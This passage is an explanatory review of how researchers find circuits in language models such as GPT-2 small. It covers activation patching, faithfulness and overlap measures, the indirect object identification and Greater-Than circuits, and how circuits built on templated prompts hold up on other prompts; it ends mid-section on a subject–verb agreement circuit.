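# Templated prompts and naturally occurring text as data for finding circuits in language models

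## Circuits, prompts and how a circuit is measured

A circuit is a subgraph of a language model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs by examining its internals. Researchers run the model on prompts that bring out the behaviour, disrupt its internal parts one at a time, and keep the parts that change the answer when disrupted. The prompts usually come from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for names, places or numbers that a program fills to generate many examples. The circuit they find therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, and a single study seldom shows how much of it comes from the prompts.

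### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token. Between input and output, the model keeps a vector for each input token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component that add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can copy something from an earlier name. MLP blocks, or feed-forward layers, transform the information at each position separately.

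A model can be represented as a graph in which each head and each MLP block is a node, with a connection from every component to every later component that takes in its output. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in it, and looks for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of these and still recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. Some researchers choose finer nodes, such as single neurons, but the logic is the same.

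### Patching one sentence

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They call this behaviour indirect object identification (IOI) and measure it by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The difference is a better measure than the logit of "Mary" alone because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

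An experiment needs two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above. For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Now no name appears twice, so "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely and the logit difference falls to roughly zero.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Researchers also call it interchange intervention, causal tracing or causal mediation analysis, though they don't always use these names for quite the same thing. Here it takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the "John" sentence and records the logit difference, then runs it on the "Sally" sentence and saves the activations. The third run uses the "John" sentence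 again, but with one head's activation replaced by its saved value from the "Sally" run, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If that head carried the information that "John" occurs twice, the information is now gone and the logit difference drops. If the head only registers that the text is English, its value was nearly the same in both sentences, so the logit difference barely changes. To test a single connection, the researcher changes only what one later component receives from the head.

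Patching corrupted values into a clean run shows which components the model needs. Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, which shows which components are enough to restore the answer. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, even though restoring either one may help a good deal.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. They point out that if the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than producing the indirect object. The circuit then leaves out components that respond only to what the two prompts have in common, including those that recognise that a name should come next.

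Ablation is the more general term for removing a component's contribution. One can set its output to zero, replace it with an average, or patch in its value from another prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The measurement therefore depended on the templates, since ordinary text doesn't provide sets of sentences with the same grammar at every position to average over.

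### Discovery as estimation

An experiment on one sentence is a demonstration, but to make a claim about a behaviour, researchers repeat the experiment over many prompts and combine the results. The workflow in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) therefore starts by specifying the behaviour with a metric and a dataset.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the procedure out in the language of statistics. Take a connection e, a clean prompt x and its corrupted partner x_corr. The score of the connection on that pair is

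S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where Y is the output metric, here the logit difference, and M_e is the value that passes along the connection. The first term comes from the patched run and the second from the clean run. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.9 after patching, the score is −0.6. The dataset consists of n such pairs, and the estimate for the connection is the mean of its scores:

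Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, xᵢ, x_corr,ᵢ).

A selection step then turns the list of means into a circuit. It usually ranks the connections by their means and keeps the highest-ranked ones. The ranking often uses absolute values, so that the circuit can include connections that work against the right answer. The number of connections kept may be fixed, or it may be the smallest number that reaches a performance target.

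The sample mean estimates an average over a population of prompts, but nobody can draw at random from "all cases of indirect object identification". Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that a task is a human concept without a formal specification and enters the procedure only as a dataset. The dataset therefore helps define what the researcher is estimating. A thousand prompts from one template give a precise mean for that template, but they don't show how the score would vary between templates, because only one template has been sampled.

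The mean can also hide variation between prompts. Suppose one connection scores −1.0 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, while another scores −0.4 on every prompt. The first ranks higher because its mean effect is larger, at −0.5, even though the model does not use it on half the prompts. Rai and colleagues object that averaging treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation, and the procedure has no step that checks this. Méloux and colleagues did measure large differences in score between prompts of the same kind.

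Exact scores are expensive. Méloux and colleagues put the cost at two forward passes for each connection and each prompt, which for GPT-2 small and a thousand prompts comes to about 65 million. Most recent work therefore uses edge attribution patching (EAP), which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) presents as a procedure in two steps: estimate a score for every connection at once, then keep the top k. The estimate is a first-order approximation,

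(z′ − z) · ∇L,

where z and z′ are the clean and corrupted activations of the component at the start of the connection, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) at the input of the component where the connection ends. In words, it multiplies the size of the change by the slope. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the connections for a prompt pair.

The approximation fails where the slope is flat at the clean prompt even though moving all the way to the corrupted one would change the output. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points on the line between the two inputs, and they found that five points were enough. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they allowed it 1,000 connections, and EAP-IG did far better. On IOI, neither method matched real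 patching when the loss was the logit difference. Both levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while patching quickly passed 0.8. Errors in the approximation can therefore make two circuits differ even when the prompts are the same.

### Faithfulness, overlap and transfer

The figures just given are values of faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both compute it as

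(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. If the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the fully ablated model and 2.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8.

This ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Some model components push against the right answer, such as the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the correct name. A circuit that leaves such components out can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does; with a logit difference of 4.2, it would score 1.2. A negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong answer more than the fully ablated model does. This can happen when a circuit is run on prompts it was not made for. For example, Rai and colleagues ran a circuit for addition on prompts that ask which object is in which box,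 and it scored −0.17. The ratio also becomes erratic when its denominator is small, which happens on prompts where the model barely prefers the right answer.

Whether a faithfulness score above 1 is desirable depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues therefore split faithfulness into two measures, one for how well a circuit performs the task and one for how closely it matches the full model, with departures in either direction counting against it. Scores are also hard to compare between studies, because small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often produce significantly different values, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

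Researchers compare the structure of two circuits using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 60 have 140 distinct connections between them and score 60/140 = 0.43. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would share less than one on average. The overlap expected by chance rises with circuit size and is about 0.03 when each circuit holds 5 per cent of the connections. A difference in size between the circuits limits the score, so a circuit of 100 connections that lies entirely inside one of 400 scores only 0.25. Jaccard overlap also counts every connection equally, regardless of how much the behaviour depends on it.

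Transfer is how faithful a circuit found on one set of prompts is on another set. Unlike Jaccard overlap, it can differ depending on which set the circuit came from. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing (for example, that diamonds are gems). The two had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, counted over components instead of connections. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A raw transfer score is hard to interpret alone, because some prompts are hard to explain with any circuit. Rai and colleagues instead measure how far it falls below the score of a circuit found on the second set of prompts itself.

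Neither measure shows whether two circuits have the same mechanism, which is the computation a circuit performs. Different circuits may perform the same computation, and several circuits may be equally faithful on the same prompts.

### From one template to web text

The narrowest kind of prompt data is a single template. To study a behaviour known as Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues used a thousand sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", in which only the event and the starting year change.

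Many studies use several templates. Wang and colleagues used 15 for IOI and filled them from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Mueller and colleagues phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares templates for subject–verb agreement. Template diversity depends on how much the templates differ in wording and structure, as well as on how many there are. For example, all 15 IOI templates introduce two people joined by "and", mention one of them again, and end in "to".

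Paraphrases, written by people or by another model, vary the wording further. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, rewords its prompts at two levels. The milder level turns a question about how acceptable a sentence is into an instruction to rate it. The stronger level also renames the labels, so "Premise:" becomes "Statement A:". *Query Circuits* (2025) compares the circuit traced for a single prompt with circuits traced for its paraphrases.

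Naturally occurring text is text that somebody wrote for a purpose other than the experiment. Researchers may keep only the sentences in a corpus that have the right form, such as those that mention two names and then repeat one, which restores some of the regularity of a template. The school science questions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark fall between the two kinds, since they are real exam questions in a fixed multiple-choice layout. A study may also use both kinds. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, tests a circuit for subject–verb agreement on other templates and on naturalistic sentences.

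Unfiltered web text, from collections such as OpenWebText or the Pile, is the furthest from templated prompts. It isn't selected to show a particular behaviour, and its sentences don't come with corrupted versions. Wang and colleagues observed one of the attention heads they studied attending to words that repeat within a short range in OpenWebText, but they had no matched pair of texts to patch between.

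Moving from templated prompts toward naturally occurring text usually trades experimental control for ecological validity. Control means holding everything fixed except the factor under study. The "John" and "Sally" prompts differ by one word and every position lines up. Wang and colleagues restricted their word lists to single-token words to preserve this alignment. Changing a name in a newspaper paragraph is harder to control because later mentions and pronouns may no longer fit. Ecological validity is how closely the test inputs resemble those the model receives in ordinary use. Templated prompts can lack it, since few people write sentences like "The store Mary and John went to had a drink."

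Controlled prompts rule out only the alternative explanations that the researcher thought of. If every IOI prompt had put the right answer first, as in "Mary and John … John", a part of the model that simply copied the first name would have looked like part of a circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues foresaw this and used both orders. They did not vary the "and" or the final "to", so they could not tell from their prompts whether the model would do the task in another way without those words. A circuit found on templates may therefore be specific to the template rather than general to the behaviour.

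## Studies built on one family of templates

IOI is one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) still describes the circuit from 2022 as a landmark. Wang and colleagues chose the task because a simple rule gives the answer. The model should predict whichever of the two names in the sentence isn't the subject of the last clause. A researcher can therefore generate thousands of prompts and know the correct answer to each in advance.

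### Two name orders and three-name sentences

The 15 IOI templates describe similar events. In thirteen of them, two people go somewhere, work there or find something, and then one gives an object to the other, as in "While Mary and John were commuting to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other two, John says something to Mary after a long argument.

Each template comes in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the name the model should produce and B is the name that occurs twice in the prompt. "Mary and John … John … Mary" is ABBA, and "John and Mary … John … Mary" is BABA.

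Wang and colleagues took their ablation averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and used the same sentences as corrupted prompts. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging a head's output over those prompts would have preserved any signal that a name is repeated. Averaging over three-name sentences removes that signal but keeps the information that the template holds constant, such as the fact that a name should come next.

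The template also supplies a wrong answer for comparison, the other name. This makes the measurement clean but narrows what the circuit explains. GPT-2 small almost always ranked "Mary" above "John", yet it gave the right name a mean probability of only 49 per cent, so about half of its probability went to other continuations. The logit difference between the two names ignores nearly all of that half. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not how it comes to produce a name at all.

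### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching, which limits activation patching to chosen routes through the model. To test whether a head directly affects the output, they replaced its activation with the one from the three-name sentence, let the change carry through to the logits, and held every other attention head at its original value. They averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

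Three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference. They act at the final "to" and attend mostly to "Mary", meaning they take most of their information from that position. They also copy what they attend to. When the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name mover heads.

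The next step was to find what directs the name movers to "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 do this, and patching them shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". These four attend mainly to the second "John", so the search moved to the heads that act at that position. The finished circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Positions in the table refer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

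| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and send the same signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | The final "to" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
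| Name mover | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements a three-step algorithm: identify the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The duplicate token and induction heads detect the repetition, the S-inhibition heads rule out the repeated name, and the name movers copy the other name.

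The column of positions depends on the templates. Researchers can average a head's effect at the second "John" over prompts only if every prompt has a second "John", and a program that fills a template can record exactly where it is. In an ordinary paragraph, someone would first have to decide which word plays the same role, and often no word does.

Templates also made it possible to ask what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They could tell the name movers which name to avoid (a token signal) or which position to avoid (a position signal). Wang and colleagues generated versions of each prompt with random names, with the two names in swapped positions, and with combinations of such changes, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each version into the original. The normal logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the name was random but the position correct, and to −0.99 when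 the name was correct but the position inverted. With both inverted it was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results fit the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

with a mean error of 7 per cent of the normal value. S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. S_tok is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

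### How complete the IOI circuit is

The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10 with every other attention head ablated, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Wang and colleagues report this as 87 per cent of the model's performance. They measured it on prompts from the same templates they had used to find the circuit.

They also found gaps even within those templates. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came about as close to the full model's average logit difference as the 26-head circuit did, so faithfulness alone did not justify including those ten heads. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Removing random sets of heads left little difference between the two, but when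 they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal opened a gap of 3.09. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout. Without any MLP after the first layer, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit.

Wang and colleagues also tested the heads without the templates, using sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the three heads in the model that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. The two previous token heads had the highest scores for attending one position back, and two of the induction heads also behaved as expected. These heads evidently have functions that aren't specific to the templates. But the experiment doesn't test whether they work together in the same way in other sentences, which the claim about a circuit requires.

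### What the word "and" does

Wang and colleagues could not say what the position signal consists of and listed this among the most interesting open questions. Adding words to the start of the prompt left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal couldn't be the absolute position of the first "John". They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Within any one template, though, moving the first "John" from before the "and" to after it also brings it two tokens closer to the second, so distance changes together with the side of the "and" that the name is on.

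Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the two. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. They trained one on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small and removed the features at the second "John" one at a time. In layer 5, which contains induction heads, three features mattered, and removing any one of them lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2. All three respond to a repeated word, and which of them responds depends on whether the word first appeared before or after an "and".

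This suggested that the position signal is the side of the "and" on which the repeated name first stood. Kissane and colleagues tested the idea by patching, without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered sentence. In the first test, the altered sentence had random names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. Only the side of the "and" stayed the same. On a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent, the model kept 93 per cent of its original logit difference.

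The second test changed a single word. When "alongside" replaced "and", the model kept only 43 per cent of the signal. It kept 68 per cent for "plus", 47 for "with", 35 for a comma and 29 for "including". The signal therefore depends heavily on the conjunction, while changes to distance, absolute position and names have little effect on it.

This result doesn't show that GPT-2 small fails on sentences with "alongside", since other layers may still supply the answer there. The "and" signal also exists outside IOI prompts. Kissane and colleagues found a similar feature in layer 3 that responds, in ordinary web text, to repeated words that earlier stood next to "and" or "or". All 15 templates contain "and" between the names, so this cue was always available. A description of the circuit in terms of "position" therefore fitted every prompt in the study, and researchers could not have corrected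 it from that data alone.

### A second case: later years

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the Greater-Than behaviour with the frame "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", varying the noun across 120 choices. Any two-digit number above 32 is a correct continuation, so they measured the total probability of the later years minus that of all other years, which came to 81.7 per cent. They had to leave out years such as 1700, which GPT-2's tokenizer keeps as one token, whereas it splits 1732 into "17" and "32". The corrupted prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", so that a component carrying the start year would promote wrong years along with right ones.

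Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit in which a few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of larger numbers. The circuit recovered 89.5 per cent of the model's performance on the template. They then tried it on other prompts, which they describe as a mainly qualitative check. It recovered 98.8 per cent of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9 per cent on a sentence about a price range. It recovered only 67.8 per cent on a bare list of rising numbers, and they had to add another MLP block and two more heads to reach 90.3 per cent.

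The prompts where a larger number is wrong were more revealing. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small used the same circuit and still predicted years after 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, it repeated 32 and relied on other components. In short lists of random numbers, which have no required order, the model also tended to predict larger numbers through the same circuit. On the original template, "the end of a war comes after its start" and "the next number is usually larger" predict the same answers. The additional prompts favour something closer to the second description, although they all use two-digit completions.

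### Templates in current benchmarks

The standard datasets have grown since then, but most still come from templates. For their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 IOI sentences from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. Some of this material comes from the 2022 study, and ChatGPT wrote much of the rest. They divided the templates and words into separate groups for training, validation and testing, so the test sentences use templates and names that weren't used to find the circuit. This improves on scoring a circuit on the templates it was found with, though the test templates still pose the same problem, with two names, one of them repeated.

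The benchmark's arithmetic set has about 75,000 addition and subtraction problems, covering all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers. A third set has 260 artificial multiple-choice questions of the form "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The rest of the benchmark is about 7,500 real exam questions in school science, but even there the corrupted prompts change the format. Some keep the question and change the order of the options or the letters that label them. A method that compares one of these prompts with the original will mostly find the parts of the model that turn an answer into a letter, because the science is the same in both.

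Researchers still use templates partly because they study small models. GPT-2 small completed 92 per cent of the benchmark's IOI prompts correctly but only 3 per cent of the easier science questions, and there is little point in looking for the circuit behind a behaviour the model lacks. Llama-3.1 8B, the largest of the four models tested, scored 71 per cent on IOI and 93 per cent on the easier science questions.

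Researchers also reuse templates because they are convenient and allow comparison with earlier work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI on GPT-2 small because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and earlier circuit studies provide a comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a community competition built on the 2025 benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit-finding track. Mueller and colleagues warn that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", so half of their tasks are ones that circuit researchers had barely studied.

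### What one family of templates can establish

A study like the one on IOI can show that, on the prompts tested, a particular set of a model's components is nearly sufficient for the behaviour, and that disrupting those components changes the answer in predictable ways. This is a substantial finding, given that nobody designed the network by hand, and it helps later researchers decide where to look. Kissane and colleagues could test the role of "and" with a few targeted patches because the earlier study had already identified the layers and the word position that mattered.

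A study built on one family of templates can't separate cues that always occur together in those templates, and it can't show how widely the model uses the circuit. The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87 per cent on its templates is equally consistent with GPT-2 small using these heads in every sentence about giving and with it using them only where "and" joins two names. A single circuit for the whole task can also hide differences in how the model processes different prompts. IOI may be an example, since Kissane and colleagues found that ABBA and BABA prompts depend on different features in layer 5.

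Wang and colleagues did not claim more than this. They compare their work to the study of model organisms in biology and write that "these highly detailed (though narrow) examples are crucial to developing a comprehensive understanding" of language models. They expected to see the same phenomena in broader circumstances. Just as biologists who study fruit flies have to check other species before they generalise, researchers who find a circuit with templates have to test it on sentences those templates could not have produced. Wang and colleagues took a first step by adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases.

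## Testing a known circuit on prompts it was not found on

Researchers can test whether a circuit explains a behaviour in general, or only on the templates used to find it, by keeping the circuit fixed and changing the prompts. Few had done this in any depth by 2024, when Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could cite only a handful of earlier attempts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Certified Circuits* (2026) evaluates circuits partly by their accuracy on shifted data, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, still list it as a weakness of patching methods that circuits found on a fixed template don't always generalise to paraphrases.

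New prompts can test both the circuit and the algorithm that researchers say it implements. The algorithm predicts an answer before anyone runs the model, and the circuit's behavior can differ from that prediction, as it did with IOI.

### Prompts that repeat both names

The published IOI algorithm removes every repeated name, so it gives no answer when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues repeated the correct name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence was about "John" instead, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, so the drop came from repeating the correct name rather than from adding a sentence. This fits an account based on detecting repetition, but the algorithm doesn't explain how the model still got most prompts right when both names were repeated.

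Wang and colleagues ran only the full model on these prompts, but Nainani and colleagues also ran the circuit. They generated 200 DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object), which insert "Mary was happy" between the two clauses, and 200 TripleIO prompts, which also add "Mary sat on a bench". In TripleIO, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a model that suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John".

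| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model did fairly well. A logit difference of 2.12 means that "Mary" gets about 89 per cent of the probability that the two names share. The circuit did better still, and on TripleIO its logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. The circuit therefore fails as an explanation of the model. Its high score is also strange, because the algorithm it was supposed to implement can't solve these prompts at all.

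### S2 hacking, step by step

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the way researchers run a circuit. They called the effect S2 hacking. S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject, which here is the "John" in the last clause.

In the original templates, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the duplicate token and induction heads had one repetition to respond to, and the circuit includes only the paths into those heads from that word. To run the circuit, a researcher replaces the signals on all other paths with an average. On a DoubleIO prompt, this removes the input from the second "Mary", which reaches the same heads in the full model.

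The effect then passes from layer to layer:

1. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (head 0 in layer 3) responds about equally to the two repeated names. In the circuit, it favours "John".
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show the same change.
3. S-inhibition head 8.6 receives their output. In the full model it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".
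4. The name movers therefore get a clear signal to avoid "John", and they copy "Mary".

The ablation determines in advance which of the two repeated names the circuit will suppress. Nobody could have noticed this on the original prompts, which repeat only one name and contain no second "Mary".

The full model has to distinguish between the names in some other way. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even when nothing is ablated, which may explain how the model gets most of these prompts right. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first in the prompt, and one previous token head, 2.2, attends mostly to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues left a full explanation to later work.

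A new search on these prompts, using the same path patching method as the 2022 study, found that all 26 of the original heads mattered again and that no other head had a large enough effect to be included. The DoubleIO circuit consists of the original 110 connections plus ten that carry the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads. The TripleIO circuit has ten more for the third "Mary". The added connections made the circuits worse at the task but better as explanations of the model, as their logit differences fell to 1.62 for DoubleIO and 0.97 for TripleIO, or 77 and 79 per cent of the model's.

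Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, which kept most of their functions, but the published circuit misdescribed the model on both variants until the researchers added the missing connections. The variants also closely resemble the original templates, with the same opening clause, the same "and" between the names and the same final "to".

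### An incidental second "Mary"

In the DoubleIO prompts, the extra "Mary" is the subject of her own sentence, so the model might be responding to her new part in the story as well as to the repetition of her name. An informal experiment on GPT-2, posted on a forum in 2026, put the second "Mary" somewhere less prominent, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control prompts replaced that "Mary" with a neutral word, as in "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts.

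The repetition made little difference. The model preferred the right name in 95.4 per cent of the control prompts and 94.5 per cent of the "Mary Park" prompts, and the logit difference dropped by 0.23 on average. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024), but it varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the logit difference would have risen in about two pairs in five.

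The duplicate token heads did detect the second "Mary", directing a little over half of their attention from it back to the first, compared with almost none from the neutral word. But the S-inhibition heads kept attending mostly to the second "John". This counts against the algorithm as a literal rule, since the model detects the repeated "Mary" but doesn't remove it. The result is compatible with the circuit's heads working roughly as usual. The drop is also far smaller than the one of more than 2 that Wang and colleagues measured. The templates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the effect of a repeated name depends on its position in the sentence.

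The experiment involved no patching, so it shows where the heads attended but not whether their attention is why the answer stayed the same. The author also asks readers to correct any mistakes, including in how the post describes the published claims, so the result is best treated as a lead to follow up.

### Searching for the worst prompts

An average over prompts can look good even if the circuit fails badly on some of them. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ranked prompts by how far each of three published circuits departed from the model. The circuits were for IOI, Greater-Than, and predicting the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. They wrote no new templates, so their test shows how a circuit can fail even on the kind of prompt it was found on.

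They measured the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(M ‖ C) = Σ M(t) log [M(t) / C(t)],

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, M(t) is the probability the full model gives to t, and C(t) is the probability the circuit gives to it when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a corrupted prompt. The divergence is 0 when the two agree completely, and it becomes large when the circuit gives little probability to a token that the model favours. Unlike the logit difference, it takes in the whole vocabulary and not only the two names.

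For each task, the evaluation paired each of 1,000 sampled clean prompts with each of 1,000 sampled corrupted prompts, giving a million pairs. The IOI circuit's output diverged from the full model's by 5.15 on average and 14.64 at most. The worst case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", run with activations from a corrupted prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden. The full model ranked "Tiffany" first, while the circuit ranked "them" first and "Daniel", a name from the corrupted prompt, third.

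Of the ten worst IOI pairs, four have "kiss" as the object, two have "necklace" and four have "basketball". The researchers point to the romantic objects and suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they grouped all their prompts by object, the results for "kiss" and "necklace" were especially bad, but the basketball pairs don't fit this explanation. The dataset has only eight objects, and the researchers did not find the components responsible.

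This version of the test is harsh because the corrupted prompt could have a different object and place, whereas only the names differed in the original dataset. The researchers' choice is defensible, since the published algorithm doesn't depend on the object or the place, so changing them shouldn't matter. But the IOI circuit was meant to explain the choice between two names, and a circuit that outputs "them" has failed at something other than that choice.

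The milder version is therefore more informative. With the object and place matched, the mean divergence fell to 0.59 and 99 per cent of pairs were below 2.5, but the maximum was 8.83. In each of the ten worst cases that the researchers list, the model's first choice was the right name, but the circuit failed at its task and chose the repeated one. All ten cases share the phrase "had a lot of fun at the".

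The Greater-Than circuit performed much better. Its maximum divergence was 0.60 on matched pairs, and its most likely continuations were permissible years even in the worst cases. Under random pairing, its worst cases arose because the original and corrupted prompts call for very different distributions. Only a few two-digit endings are later than the "94" in "1694", while nearly all are later than the "01" in a corrupted year.

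The same paper gives the number of pairs a search like this needs. If a researcher draws 1,049 pairs independently and takes the value at the 99.5th percentile, there is a 95 per cent probability that it will be at least as high as the true 99th percentile. For a templated dataset, this guarantee covers only sentences that the templates can produce.

### A circuit for agreement, tested more widely

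*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) gives the strongest example of a circuit that still works on prompts outside its template. The researchers studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model. They searched for the circuit on prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", where the next word should be "is" even though the nearest noun is plural.

Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and pruned the set by trial, and they don't claim the circuit is complete. At least one other head carries some of the same information.

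They tested the circuit by swapping. For each sentence they had a partner that differed only in the number of the subject, such as "The guards near the doctors". They ran the first sentence with the circuit's activations taken from the partner and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the partner's verb:

sufficiency = (G_b − G_swap) / (G_b − G_s).

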